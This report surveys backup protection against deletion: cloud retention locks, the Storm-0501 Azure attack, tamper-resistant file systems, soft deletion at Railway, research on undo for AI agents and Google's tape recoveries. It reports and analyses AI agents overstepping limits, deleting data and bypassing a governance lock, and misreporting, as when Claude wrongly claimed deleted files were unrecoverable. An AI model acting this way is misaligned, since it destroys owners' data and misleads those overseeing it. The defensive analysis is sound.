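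Disk snapshots have their own locks. According to AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshot lock concepts*, a governance lock on a snapshot takes effect immediately, but users with the right permissions can undo it at any time. AWS also offers a logically air-gapped vault, on which a compliance lock is always active.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has immutability policies that can be unlocked or locked. An unlocked policy blocks deletion and overwriting of files, but an administrator can delete the policy or shorten its retention period. Once the policy is locked, nobody can do either, though administrators can still extend the period, up to five times if the policy covers a container (Azure's equivalent of a bucket). Microsoft intends the unlocked state for testing and recommends locking a policy within about 24 hours.

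A locked policy on one container also stops Azure from deleting the whole storage account that holds it, but Microsoft warns that an unlocked policy does not. A file can have an unlocked policy even in a container whose default policy is locked. According to Microsoft, if someone uploads a file with its own policy, that policy stays unlocked until someone explicitly locks it.

Customers understandably put off locking a policy, because mistakes are permanent. In *WORM blob storage on Azure*, a question on Microsoft's forum, a user testing the feature had locked three small files for 146,000 days, or 400 years.

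Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* describes a similar retention policy, which sets a minimum age for deletion and covers both existing and new files in the bucket. While the policy is unlocked, anyone who can update the bucket can shorten or remove it, according to Google Cloud's *Use and lock retention policies*. Once someone locks it, users can only lengthen it. To remove a locked policy, the owner has to wait until every file reaches the required age and then delete the bucket. Google also offers Object Retention Lock, which sets the retention period for individual files.

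| Lock | Who can shorten or remove it | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock, governance mode | Users with the bypass permission | Users who can set locks |
| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | Nobody | Users who can set locks |
| AWS Vault Lock, governance mode | Users with the right permissions | The same users |
| AWS Vault Lock, compliance mode | Users with the right permissions during the cooling-off period, then nobody | The same |
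| Azure policy, unlocked | Users who can manage the policy | The same users |
| Azure policy, locked | Nobody | Users who can manage the policy, at most five times for a container |
| Google Cloud policy, unlocked | Users who can update the bucket | The same users |
| Google Cloud policy, locked | Nobody | Users who can update the bucket |

AWS calls a vault "locked" in governance mode even though an administrator can unlock it, while on Azure and Google Cloud "locked" means that nobody can. A company that asks its supplier only whether the backups are locked may therefore not learn whether an administrator can unlock them.

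Customers can't inspect the provider's systems, so they have to take these promises partly on trust. Cohasset Associates, a records management firm, has assessed the AWS and Azure locks against US rules for keeping financial records. The assessments offer some reassurance, but they did not test how well the locks resist an intruder.

### One agent and four buckets

Suppose a company gives an AI agent full administrator rights in its AWS account and tells it to save money by emptying old storage. The agent finds a large database backup in a bucket, wrongly decides that nobody needs it, and tries to delete it.

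If the bucket has no retention lock, the agent's first request deletes the backup file. The agent reports the deletion as a saving, and the company has no backup to restore from.

In a versioned bucket, the first request also seems to work. S3 reports success but only adds a delete marker, which hides the file from normal listings. The old version remains, and an engineer who knows where to look can recover it if the agent stops here. But the hidden version still takes up space, so the bill does not fall. An agent that checks its results might well notice this, list the old versions and permanently delete each one by its version ID. Versioning is good at undoing accidental deletions, but this agent intends to free the space.

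A governance lock blocks the request to delete a version, and the agent gets an "Access Denied" error. But full administrator rights include the bypass permission, so an agent that has them can resend the request with the bypass header. If that agent uses the AWS console, the website for managing an account, it won't see the error, because the console adds the header by default.

Such an error might stop an agent, but it would be unwise to count on it, because the agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both found another way to continue when they ran into an obstacle. A governance lock is much more useful when the agent's account lacks the bypass permission and cannot grant itself more permissions.

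With a compliance lock, S3 rejects a request to delete the locked copy, even if the request includes the governance-bypass header. The agent cannot shorten the retention period or switch the file to governance mode, even with the root user's password. It can still add a delete marker, which might make a hurried engineer think the backup is gone. It can also turn off the nightly backup job, since the lock covers only existing copies. The agent could destroy the locked copy before its retention period ends only by deleting the company's whole AWS account.

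### Storm-0501: intruders with full rights on Azure

The best public test of these locks is an attack that Microsoft described in August 2025. The ransomware group Storm-0501 broke into a large company with several subsidiaries and took over a Global Administrator account, the most powerful type in Microsoft's identity system. The group used this account to make itself an owner of the Azure subscriptions it could reach, which let it send almost any request that the company's own administrators could.

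The group first looked for valuable data and the protections around it, including resource locks and immutability policies. After copying data to its own servers, it began deleting disk snapshots, virtual machine restore points, parts of the company's backup vaults and, above all, storage accounts.

Resource locks and immutability policies blocked some of these requests, so the group removed multiple locks and policies and then continued erasing data across various subscriptions.

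Microsoft does not say whether the deleted policies were locked, but they were almost certainly unlocked, since according to Azure's documentation nobody can delete a locked one. If so, the attacked company had turned on immutable storage but never locked the policies. Unlocked policies would have prevented many accidents, but they only slowed an intruder who knew what they were.

Where the immutability policies prevented deletion, Storm-0501 tried to make the data unreadable instead. It created an encryption key in Azure, used it to encrypt the remaining data and then deleted the key. Microsoft does not explain how this worked on files that nobody could overwrite. Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default, so the company could restore the key and read its data.

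Microsoft's conclusion that this waiting period prevents ransomware attacks of this type seems too confident. The same article advises customers to turn on purge protection, which prevents immediate, permanent deletion from a key vault. This advice suggests that an administrator can otherwise cut the waiting period short. Storm-0501 had also created the key vault, so it had some control over the settings. The victim may have been lucky that the group did not permanently delete the key.

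The group then demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams, using the account of one of the victim's own users.

This is a single case, and Microsoft does not say how much data survived or whether the victim paid. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in showing that Azure's protections work. But its account is more believable because it includes protections that failed, and the test was severe because the intruders had full rights and were trying to remove the locks. The immutability policies that survived worked as intended. The resource locks did much worse, so it is odd that Microsoft still recommends them in the same article as protection against malicious deletion.

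Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, expects other groups to adopt this technique, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Actor Deletes Data and Backups Post-Exfiltration on Azure*.

### What a lock leaves open

A lock preserves whatever is in the backup, including damage. If a company locks each nightly backup for 30 days and takes 40 days to notice that a faulty program is corrupting its database, it is left with about 30 backups, all containing corrupted data.

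*Timelock Drive* (Rosenblum, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for recovery as R > L, where R is how far back the owner can restore and L is the delay before discovery. It cites a Google report that puts the median time to discover an intrusion at five days in 2024, with at least 99% discovered within five months. A 30-day lock would therefore be long enough for a typical intrusion but not for those that take longest to discover.

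A locked copy is also useless without its encryption key. Google Cloud partly addresses this by refusing to destroy a key in its key management service while it encrypts files still under a locked policy. Closing the account can also defeat a lock, because AWS deletes the contents of a closed account's backup vaults after 90 days, even if they were locked.

Retention locks don't prevent theft, because they still allow backups to be read. Storm-0501 copied its victim's data before deleting anything, so it could still have threatened to publish the data even if every backup had survived. On AWS, someone with the right permissions can share a disk snapshot in a locked vault with another account, because Vault Lock covers only requests made through AWS Backup and the sharing request goes through a different service. AWS recommends using separate permissions to block this sharing.

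An administrator can also obstruct a restore without deleting anything. AWS warns that disabling the machine image behind a virtual machine's backup prevents anyone from restoring that backup until the image is enabled again. This is easy to reverse once people understand the cause, but it could waste hours during an outage.

### Servers whose administrator controls the disk and the clock

Cloud locks work largely because the customer's administrators do not control the provider's disks or clocks. A company that keeps backups on a server it manages itself often lacks this separation. The server's administrator, called root on Linux, can reformat the disk or bypass the file system and write to the disk directly. Root can also set the clock forward until every lock appears to have expired.

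Linux has an "immutable" setting for files, but Guardiola Múzquiz, González-Gómez and Soriano-Salvador point out in *The Reverse File System* that an administrator can turn it off. *TEE-aided Write Protection Against Privileged Data Tampering* (2019) warns that malicious software can change the system time, so a system that deletes old versions by age cannot rely on the dates on the files.

VaultFS (Caporaso, Bianchi and Quaglia, 2024) is a Linux file system designed to lock files even against root, using software alone. A program can write a new file from beginning to end in one session, and after that nobody can change or delete it until its protection period ends. The owner chooses the period when starting VaultFS, and by default root cannot alter it later.

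Most of the work in VaultFS is blocking ways to bypass the file system. VaultFS intercepts and refuses attempts to open the underlying disk. It also blocks unmounting, which detaches a file system from a running computer, because root could otherwise unmount VaultFS and overwrite the disk directly. An optional setting allows only approved programs to write files, so that an intruder cannot fill the disk with junk that nobody can delete.

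VaultFS measures time by counting the total seconds it has been running, rather than by reading the system clock, and saves the count to disk. If the count is 1,000,000 when a program creates a backup with 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) of protection, VaultFS blocks deletion of the backup until the count passes 3,592,000. Changing the computer's date has no effect. If the server is switched off for a week, the count stops and the backup stays protected for a week longer than planned.

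Caporaso and colleagues tried VaultFS with seven backup tools and methods, including ordinary copying. All worked, although two needed an extra option. Copying a 3-gigabyte file took at most 10% longer than with Ext4, a standard Linux file system. They reported no test attacks on VaultFS, so the argument for its security depends on its design.

The design assumes that the kernel, the core of the operating system, has no flaws that would let an attacker run code inside it, and that VaultFS starts before an attacker can run any commands. The second assumption is hard to meet because root can usually change what a server loads at its next start. Caporaso and colleagues suggest loading the operating system from a central machine that the attacker does not control. They believe their assumptions fit the overwhelming majority of security incidents, but they give no figures to support this.

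VaultFS is easier to bypass on a rented cloud server, because the server's disk is a virtual volume that anyone with the right credential can delete through the control plane, as the agent did at PocketOS. Software inside the server can't block that deletion. VaultFS would therefore suit a company's own backup server better than a virtual machine in the same cloud account as the data.

Members of the same group followed VaultFS with VFSMon in 2025. VaultFS needs its own disk or partition, whereas VFSMon can protect chosen files and folders on any Linux file system. It keeps its own time and can protect a future backup file from the moment a program first writes to it. Manenti, Caporaso and colleagues acknowledge one gap in *VFSMon*. Linux allows a file to have several names, and VFSMon does not cover a second, unprotected name that already existed when protection began. VFSMon also runs inside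 the kernel, so it has the same basic weakness as VaultFS.

Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues moved the lock out of the server by building Socarrat, a small computer that plugs into a server by USB and looks like an ordinary external disk. It works out from the incoming data whether the server is adding to the end of a protected file or changing existing content, and it discards the changes. The parts cost about €100. Socarrat is meant for logs, the running records of what a system has done, so it can help investigate a deletion but is not a general replacement for a backup store.

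Timelock Drive, presented by Rosenblum and colleagues in July 2026, is the most convincing of these designs. It puts a small controller between the server and its disk, and every read and write passes through the controller. The server can freeze a block, a small fixed-size piece of the disk, indefinitely. When the backup software no longer needs the block, it sends the controller an unfreeze request, which starts a countdown of, say, 60 days. Nobody can overwrite the block until the countdown ends, so an intruder who takes over the server and requests to unfreeze every block on the first day still has to wait 60 days. S3's variable retention works in much the same way.

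The controller's program is only about 400 lines long, which made it practical for Rosenblum and colleagues to prove mathematically that it enforces the lock. The lock holds even if an intruder completely controls the backup software, which runs on the server. In some earlier designs, a solid-state drive both enforced the lock and managed old versions, and researchers found a way to erase those versions despite the lock. The controller's program is less likely to contain such mistakes because it is smaller and has only one job.

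Rosenblum and colleagues ran 18 samples of real ransomware against the system and recovered the files every time. Ordinary ransomware probably doesn't try to defeat this type of lock, so the proof is better evidence than the samples. The slowdown was under 1% on both hard disks and solid-state drives, but they measured it with the controller's program running on the same machine as the backup software. This avoided delays from the network link to their separate prototype, a Raspberry Pi. They could not find a commercial device that would let them run the program next to the disk, as the design intends, so a company can't yet buy this protection. The design also doesn't cover physical attacks, so someone who can reach the drive can still steal or destroy it.

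## Soft deletion and undo: recovery within a time limit

Soft deletion delays the effect of a deletion request, whereas a retention lock blocks the request. The data disappears from normal view at once, but the provider erases it only after a waiting period, during which the customer can undo the deletion.

Soft deletion is less burdensome than a lock. A company that locks a file for 30 days by mistake has to pay to store it for all 30 days. With soft deletion, the company can delete any file when it wants and pays at most for a short period of extra storage. A provider can therefore turn the feature on for every customer, including those who never think about backups. The drawback is that somebody has to undo an unwanted deletion before the waiting period ends.

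### The waiting period and the weekend

Data survives a soft deletion only if:

detection time + response time < waiting period

Detection time runs from the deletion until someone notices it. Response time covers everything after that, such as finding the person allowed to cancel the deletion and working out how to do it.

Suppose the waiting period is 48 hours and someone deletes a database at 18:00 on Friday. The provider erases it at 18:00 on Sunday. The first employee back in the office notices at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours after the deletion and 15 hours too late. A 72-hour period would have left nine hours to respond. If Monday were a public holiday and nobody noticed until 09:00 on Tuesday, 87 hours after the deletion, even 72 hours would be too short.

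Some recovery periods can end before staff return to work. NetApp storage systems keep a deleted volume for at least 12 hours by default, so a volume deleted at 18:00 may be gone by 06:00 the next morning. The database company ScyllaDB used to delete a cluster's nightly backups along with the cluster. It now keeps them for one day by default, which does not cover a weekend.

Even with a long recovery period, some deleted data can be unrecoverable. According to Qlik's *App deletion lifecycle events and soft-delete recovery*, customers of that analytics service have 14 days to restore a deleted app. But Qlik erases an app immediately if it is less than 45 minutes old when deleted, and a restored app comes back without its notes, tags, alerts and subscriptions.

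### Railway before and after April 2026

At Railway, the host that PocketOS used, whether a volume could be recovered depended on how it was deleted. When Railway (2025) introduced a 48-hour wait for deleted projects that March, it explained that customers often begged for a project back and that staff could only sometimes restore it. The web dashboard later offered the same 48 hours for volumes, but the volumeDelete command in the API, the interface that programs use, erased a volume at once.

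On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer lost production data this way with no AI agent involved. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) explained that the database could not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer tried to clear the conflict by deleting one through the API, but deleted the wrong one. When asked whether Railway had a snapshot or backup that could help, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

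PocketOS lost its volume through the same command but got its data back. The forum thread doesn't show why the outcomes differed. Publicity may have helped PocketOS, since Crane's post had spread widely. The employee in the thread did not mention the offsite "disaster backups" that Abdelwahab described two weeks later. Perhaps the volume discussed there had no usable copy, or nobody looked for one.

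In either case, the customer could not have planned on it. Abdelwahab describes the disaster backups as protection against hardware failure, natural disasters and the loss of a data centre, and does not mention deletion by the customer. A customer who can't see a copy doesn't know how old it is, can't test it and has no agreed time for getting it back. If the provider declines to search for it, the customer has no agreement to cite. Such copies can help, but a recovery plan needs a copy that the owner is entitled to restore.

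Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, records that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. In *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), a customer who deleted a production volume on 5 May was told that a link in their email would restore it within 48 hours, a very different answer from the one given in April.

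Some older limits remain. Railway still warns that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and the warning mentions no waiting period. Customers can restore backups only into the same project and environment, so the backups are of little use once the project is gone.

### Finding the undo button

The 48-hour window helps only customers who know how to recover a volume. In July 2026 a team cleaning up its volumes deleted one that a development database still needed. The team noticed in time and tried to attach the volume to a running service. The command reported success, but the data remained inaccessible, and the team lost it. According to the reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a volume awaiting deletion is effectively frozen, and the way to recover it is through a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators.

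The link does not always work either. In *Cannot restore my volume*, injung clicked it and nothing happened, but then restored the volume from the project's activity feed. Testing the undo once on an unimportant volume would reveal such problems before an important one needs to be restored.

Users can also mistake the delay for a fault. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained in August that Railway's tools kept reporting a volume as deleted while it stayed on the list. The customer tried to delete it five times, by several routes, before learning that the first attempt had worked and the volume was in a 48-hour waiting period. The success message had not mentioned the wait. An AI agent that checks its own work could easily conclude that the deletion had failed and look for a more forceful command.

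### When the volume survives but the data does not

A volume's undo feature covers only deletion of the volume itself. A database keeps its tables inside the volume, so someone who can log in to the database can delete them without deleting the volume.

docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, describes what happens then. In Postgres, a widely used database program, a schema is a named group of tables. The command DROP SCHEMA, with the option CASCADE, deletes the group and everything in it. Someone ran it on the live database of a children's science education business and deleted its bookings, customer records and financial records. The owner asked for help 20 minutes later.

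Twenty minutes is well within 48 hours, but there was no deletion to cancel, because Railway's systems showed the volume intact and the database running normally. The owner cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same treatment. Railway replied that PocketOS had lost a volume, which Railway has safeguards for, while this was a valid command inside the customer's own database. Railway could not reverse it unless the customer had made backups.

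The owner had a copy of the database's files from before any restart, and closed the thread while still trying to rebuild the records from the write-ahead log, where Postgres stores each change. The owner's final comment asked Railway to state more clearly that its Backups feature does not protect against DROP commands. The feature does seem to protect against them, since a snapshot from the previous night would have contained the tables, but no snapshot existed. Customers therefore need snapshots as well as the volume undo.

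In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude saying that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of course notes, and that nobody could restore them. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces the message. But Baude recovered the files through the file storage service Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

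Dropbox keeps earlier versions of each file, so its undo worked at the file level, where the damage occurred. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, stresses that Claude could not reach this history. That is plausible, but Cross also notes that neither the model nor the way it reached the files is public, so it is safer to conclude only that Claude did not touch the history. Claude's message was wrong in the same way as the Replit agent's claim that a rollback would not work, so an owner should check for older versions whatever the agent reports.

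### Research on undo for AI agents

Computer scientists have studied undo since well before AI agents. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the "saga", a long database job split into steps, each paired with another step that makes up for it if the job fails. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply this idea to agents and sort their actions by what it takes to undo them:

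- Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
- A reversible action has an exact opposite. An agent that creates a file can delete it.
- A compensable action has no exact opposite, but a further action can bring about an acceptable result, usually at a cost. An agent can cancel a ticket and pay the fee, or follow a mistaken email with a correction.
- An irreversible action has no acceptable remedy. Their examples include deleting the only copy of some data.

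The last example shows that the category depends on the system as well as on the command. The same volumeDelete request was irreversible at Railway in early April 2026 and reversible for 48 hours in May. Zhai and colleagues argue from their definitions that only better tools, not a better agent, can undo the harm from an action that has already happened. The proof is very short because the conclusion follows mostly from the definitions, but the practical advice is good. A company can choose a provider that delays deletion rather than count on a smarter model to bring back a deleted disk.

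An agent could also check whether an action can be undone before taking it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks up each proposed action in a hand-written list of tools and their opposites and tries to assemble a sequence that would undo it. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so one step with no remedy brings the score to zero. POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80.

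Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two, which had scored highest without POLAR, got worse. Because the scores measure only task completion, the experiment is better evidence of how blocking actions interferes with tasks than of how much harm it prevents.

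The most detailed study of whether undo works comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November. They put agent actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on anything outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent's user can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user |
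| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can reverse or make up for it | Never act alone |

R1 requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the user can restore it without anyone's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. PocketOS's deletion would fail the second requirement because only Railway could restore the data.

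An action can move into R1 through state capture, which means saving the earlier state before the agent acts. Before an agent edits a private file, for example, the surrounding system saves a copy and confirms that the save worked. If the save fails, the action returns to its stricter class. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier only checks for this confirmation, so whoever runs the agent has to supply the copy and the means of restoring it.

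They classified 536 tools from 20 servers that connect AI models to other software, and placed 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. The labels are drafts and not very dependable. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original labels, and most of the other 73 were stricter.

Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their rules would have paused an agent for approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their rules would have paused the agent before that action in all 29 runs, while a simple rule requiring approval before every change would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule.

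This is less impressive than it looks for protecting backups, because all 11 of the extra cases came from treating visits to web pages as a way for data to leak, which has nothing to do with deletion. In the other 18 cases, asking before every change did just as well. All the runs also used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced. Nobody knows what the agents or their users would have done after a pause.

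The recovery experiments are more useful to an owner. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit text files and then tried to undo its edits. In eight cases, a second writer had changed the same file in between, and restoring the saved copy erased that writer's work every time. A method that merged the versions kept the later work in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. Where both edits changed the same line, the method stopped and left the decision to a person.

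They found the same problem in a small database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action deleted the row too. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so comparing only these two states would have made the recovery look perfect. A company that restores a volume 40 hours after a deletion has the same problem on a larger scale if it has taken orders in a replacement database in the meantime.

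Such experiments are rare. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works in June, mostly on agents that keep memories and other records between tasks. Only 27, about 6%, offered any way to roll back decisions that bad records had affected, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so the shortage is probably real within that field, although they don't claim to have found every relevant work. Waghmare and Sufi have since reported some recovery results, but on small artificial files and databases.

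### Is the platform's undo enough?

There is a good case that soft deletion is enough protection against honest mistakes. A person or agent that deletes the wrong thing has no reason to empty the undo store too, and the owner usually notices in time. PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April all discovered their losses within about a day. A reliable 48-hour undo would have let all three recover their data without a separate backup system, and probably with less effort than any other protection.

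But soft deletion does not cover every honest mistake. The DROP SCHEMA command left nothing for the platform to undo, and a faulty program that slowly corrupts records may go unnoticed for weeks. An agent told to free up space might also empty the undo store with no bad intent. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer had the same reason to ask how to force a deletion through, because the old volume still took up space and the service could not be redeployed. When ddsna looked for a way to do this on Railway about a year earlier, a volume could be restored but not deleted sooner. Being unable to skip the delay annoyed people, but it is also what makes the delay useful.

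Soft deletion is much weaker protection against someone who wants the data gone, because many products let the person who deletes the data also control the waiting period. ScyllaDB lets anyone deleting a cluster choose to keep its backups for anywhere from zero to 60 days. NetApp's *volume recovery-queue commands* describes a command that lets an administrator change the waiting period of a volume already in the queue. AWS's Recycle Bin keeps deleted disks and snapshots that match a rule, but *Considerations for Recycle Bin* explains that the rule can exempt items with a certain label. If it does, an intruder who is allowed to add that label can bypass the Recycle Bin by labeling a snapshot before deleting it. The recoverable key in the Storm-0501 attack may also have survived only because the group did not purge it.

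A provider can close these gaps by preventing anyone, including the account's owner, from shortening the period. Soft deletion then works like a retention lock whose countdown starts with the deletion request, much as S3's variable retention does when an owner releases a hold. An intruder with every permission in the account could still request the deletion but would have to wait out the period.

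The length of the recovery period still matters because an intruder can choose when it starts. If the office closes at 18:00 on a Thursday for a four-day holiday and reopens at 09:00 on Tuesday, nobody may look at the system for 111 hours. If the intruder deletes data just after closing, a 48-hour recovery period would expire on Saturday evening without the intruder changing any settings.

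## Offline backups: copies that no network can reach

No request sent over a network can alter or delete an offline backup, whatever credentials the sender holds. This protection does not depend on a waiting period that an intruder could outlast.

A tape in a cupboard meets this strict definition, and so does an external disk in a drawer until someone plugs it in. *CIS Control 10.5*, an item on a security checklist, has almost the same test, "not accessible via a network connection". In a discussion of security rules for companies that issue website certificates, Josefowitz (2022, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*) goes a little further and argues that crossing an air gap should require physical tampering that leaves evidence, such as a cable where none should be. Turning off a wireless card in software would therefore not create an air gap.

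Large organisations often keep backup tapes in a tape library, a cabinet in which a robot fetches and loads tapes on command. Someone who controls the library's software may be able to load a tape and overwrite it, so a tape is strictly offline only after a person has removed it from the library.

Cold cloud storage, the cheap kind for rarely used files, is also online, although Microsoft's *Archive a blob* calls Azure's archive tier "an offline tier". Microsoft means that users must wait up to 15 hours before they can read or modify an archived file. An intruder can delete the file without that wait. If it has been in the tier for less than 180 days, Microsoft charges the victim for the remaining days. According to Microsoft, a single batch request can also carry many deletions. The archive tier therefore needs a retention lock, like any other online storage.

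### Getting data out of a cloud and onto a shelf

Suppose a company wants to copy a 10-terabyte cloud database to tape, using a one-gigabit-per-second connection and one tape drive that handles 120 megabytes per second. Raymond Blum, who led a team responsible for Google's backups, gives that speed for an older type of drive in *Solidifying The Cloud*. The times below for export, removal and custody are rough guesses, and the others are calculated from the speeds.

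| Step | What happens | Delay | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | The cloud service writes the database out as ordinary files | 3 hours | Little, once someone has written a script |
| Transfer | The files travel to a computer the company controls | 22 hours | Little |
| Writing | The drive copies the files to about a dozen tapes | 23 hours | Someone changes the tapes |
| Verification | Software reads the tapes back and checks them | 23 hours | Someone loads each tape again |
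| Removal | A person labels and packs the tapes | 1 hour | All manual |
| Custody | A courier takes them to another site, where staff record them | 1 day | Manual, and continues for as long as the tapes exist |

The tapes are offline after three days. Newer drives are several times faster, and the company could save almost a day by writing to tape while the data arrives. But if it repeats the three-day process every week, its newest offline copy can be ten days old, because data exported on a Friday evening is offline by Monday evening and the next set isn't ready until a week later.

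Google verifies its tapes by comparing checksums, short values calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly change if the file does. It can't compare a tape with the live database, because the database has changed since the export. According to High Scalability's *How Google Backs Up the Internet Along With Exabytes of Other Data*, a summary of a talk by Blum, Google also continuously restores a random 5% of its backups. Blum notes that tapes fail less often than disks, but that nobody sees the failure until they try to read the tape.

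Google therefore writes a fifth tape for every four. Each bit on it records whether the matching bits on the other four add up to an odd or even number. If the four bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, they add up to three, so the fifth tape stores a 1 for "odd". If the second tape breaks, the remaining three bits add up to three, which is already odd, so the missing bit must be 0. Google can rebuild any one of the five tapes this way. High Scalability reports that Google lost hundreds of tapes a month without losing the data on them.

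Custody of tapes is harder to automate. At Google, software prepared the shipping labels and checked that packages had arrived, but people still did the packing. In *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure*, a draft for NIST, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2026) recommend an inventory that records where each tape is, what it contains and how it is encrypted. They also suggest tracking devices for sensitive media and, for extremely sensitive information, self-destruction mechanisms, some of them remotely controlled, though they warn that an attacker could trigger these. A tape that someone can destroy remotely is not strictly offline, so a remotely controlled mechanism would be an odd choice for a last backup.

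### A vault that connects for two hours a day

Some products avoid the manual work by using a storage vault whose data ports open only during scheduled copies. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider this less strict than full physical and network separation. They advise organisations to choose between the two based on the value of the data and the abilities of the likely attacker.

A vault that connects for two hours a day is exposed about 8% of the time, so it is well protected against a mistaken command that arrives at a random moment. The risk is higher if the company schedules its clean-up scripts for the same quiet hours as its backups, as many do.

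Connecting the backup only 8% of the time does little to stop an intruder, who has to wait at most 22 hours for the next connection. An intruder who stays for a month sees about 30 connections. ZDNet's *Ransomware victims thought their backups were safe. They were wrong* quotes an NCSC warning that attackers may launch ransomware when they know the backup storage is connected. If an administrator of the live systems can open the port, an intruder with that administrator's credentials doesn't need to wait.

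A better design lets only the vault open the port, and it accepts new copies without allowing changes to old ones. An intruder could then do little harm to existing copies even during the two hours. But the main protection then comes from the ban on changes, and the schedule adds fairly little.

Offline backups also copy damaged data along with the good. Chris Clements of the security firm Cerberus Sentinel, quoted by IT Security Guru (2020), argues that offline backups offer limited protection against sophisticated ransomware because many attackers wait a long time before activating it. By then, the backups may contain the malware too. To address this risk, the NCSC's *Mitigating malware and ransomware attacks* advises scanning backups before restoring from them.

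Clements's point is fair, but it applies equally to online backups. A backup that contains dormant ransomware usually still has good data. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend storing data separately from applications so that an owner can restore one without the other. They also recommend keeping copies meant for recovery from attacks much longer than ordinary backups. Offline storage helps with this because an intruder who is waiting to attack can't remove the older tapes.

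### Gmail, February 2011

Google has described two large recoveries from tape. The first followed a software update that deleted mail from Gmail accounts on 27 February 2011. Treynor (2011), in *Gmail back soon for everyone*, put the share of affected users at 0.02%. Gmail kept several copies of each mailbox in different data centres, but they all used the storage software that contained the bug, and according to High Scalability every copy was left empty.

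The tape backups survived because they ran on different software. According to Blum, reading them took less than two days. By around noon on 1 March, Google had read the last users' data off the tapes but still had to process it and move it into their mailboxes. Late in the evening of 2 March, Treynor reported that Gmail should be back to normal for the vast majority of those affected. Google later judged that four days without mail was perhaps too long and chose 24 hours as a starting point for its limit.

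Google has not said how much data it restored. To show the scale of the problem, Blum used a press estimate of 200,000 tapes, which he called unsubstantiated. At two hours per tape, reading them all within two days would take more than 8,000 drives. There were actually fewer tapes, spread over many sites, which helped because no single building could have powered that many drives.

Blum says that Google recovered all the lost mail, though not all of it from tape. The newest messages had not reached the tapes yet, so engineers pieced them together from logs and other systems that keep data for some hours after passing it on. Mail sent to affected users during a 20-hour period probably bounced, in which case Gmail never received it and backups could not restore it.

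Treynor called these tapes offline, but they may not have met the strict definition. According to Google's account of the later Music recovery, the Music tapes, unlike Gmail's, went by truck to off-site storage. Gmail's tapes therefore probably stayed in libraries where a robot could load them. That was enough to protect them from a bug in the disk software, but perhaps not from an intruder who controlled the tape system.

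### Google Music, March 2012

The second recovery is closer to the AI agent cases, because it began with a program that had permission to delete files and deleted the wrong ones. Google Music, a service for storing and playing songs, used an automated process to erase tracks that users had deleted. Google redesigned this process to run faster and first ran the new version on 6 February 2012. Its stages worked from temporary copies of the data and depended on careful timing. As the service grew, some stages took longer, so later stages sometimes acted on outdated information.

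Nobody noticed the deletions for 29 days. On 6 March a user reported that some songs were being skipped, and two days later engineers found that the process had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio tracks belonging to 21,000 users. Railway's 48-hour undo window and Qlik's 14-day window would both have expired long before then.

The tapes held 436,223 of the missing tracks, or about 73%. Restoring them required recalling 5,337 tapes and extracting 1.5 petabytes of data. Typing the 5,475 restore commands by hand would have taken more than three days, so engineers wrote a program to send them. The tapes arrived by truck, and technicians loaded them by hand because earlier exercises had shown this to be hundreds of times faster than using the robots.

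An outside company had mistakenly left 1,862 tapes, more than a third of the total, out of the first delivery. Another 17 tapes were bad, so Google had to send for the extra tapes it kept for rebuilding them. Over 99.95% of the restore was complete by the morning of 11 March, but an unrelated failure occupied the Music team for two days, and users got their tracks back on 13 March.

The process deleted the other 161,000 or so tracks before Google could back them up to tape. Most were purchased or promotional songs, which Google replaced from its store. Users had uploaded the rest, and Google had the Music software on their computers send the files again. A company whose customers don't keep their own copies would have lost those files.

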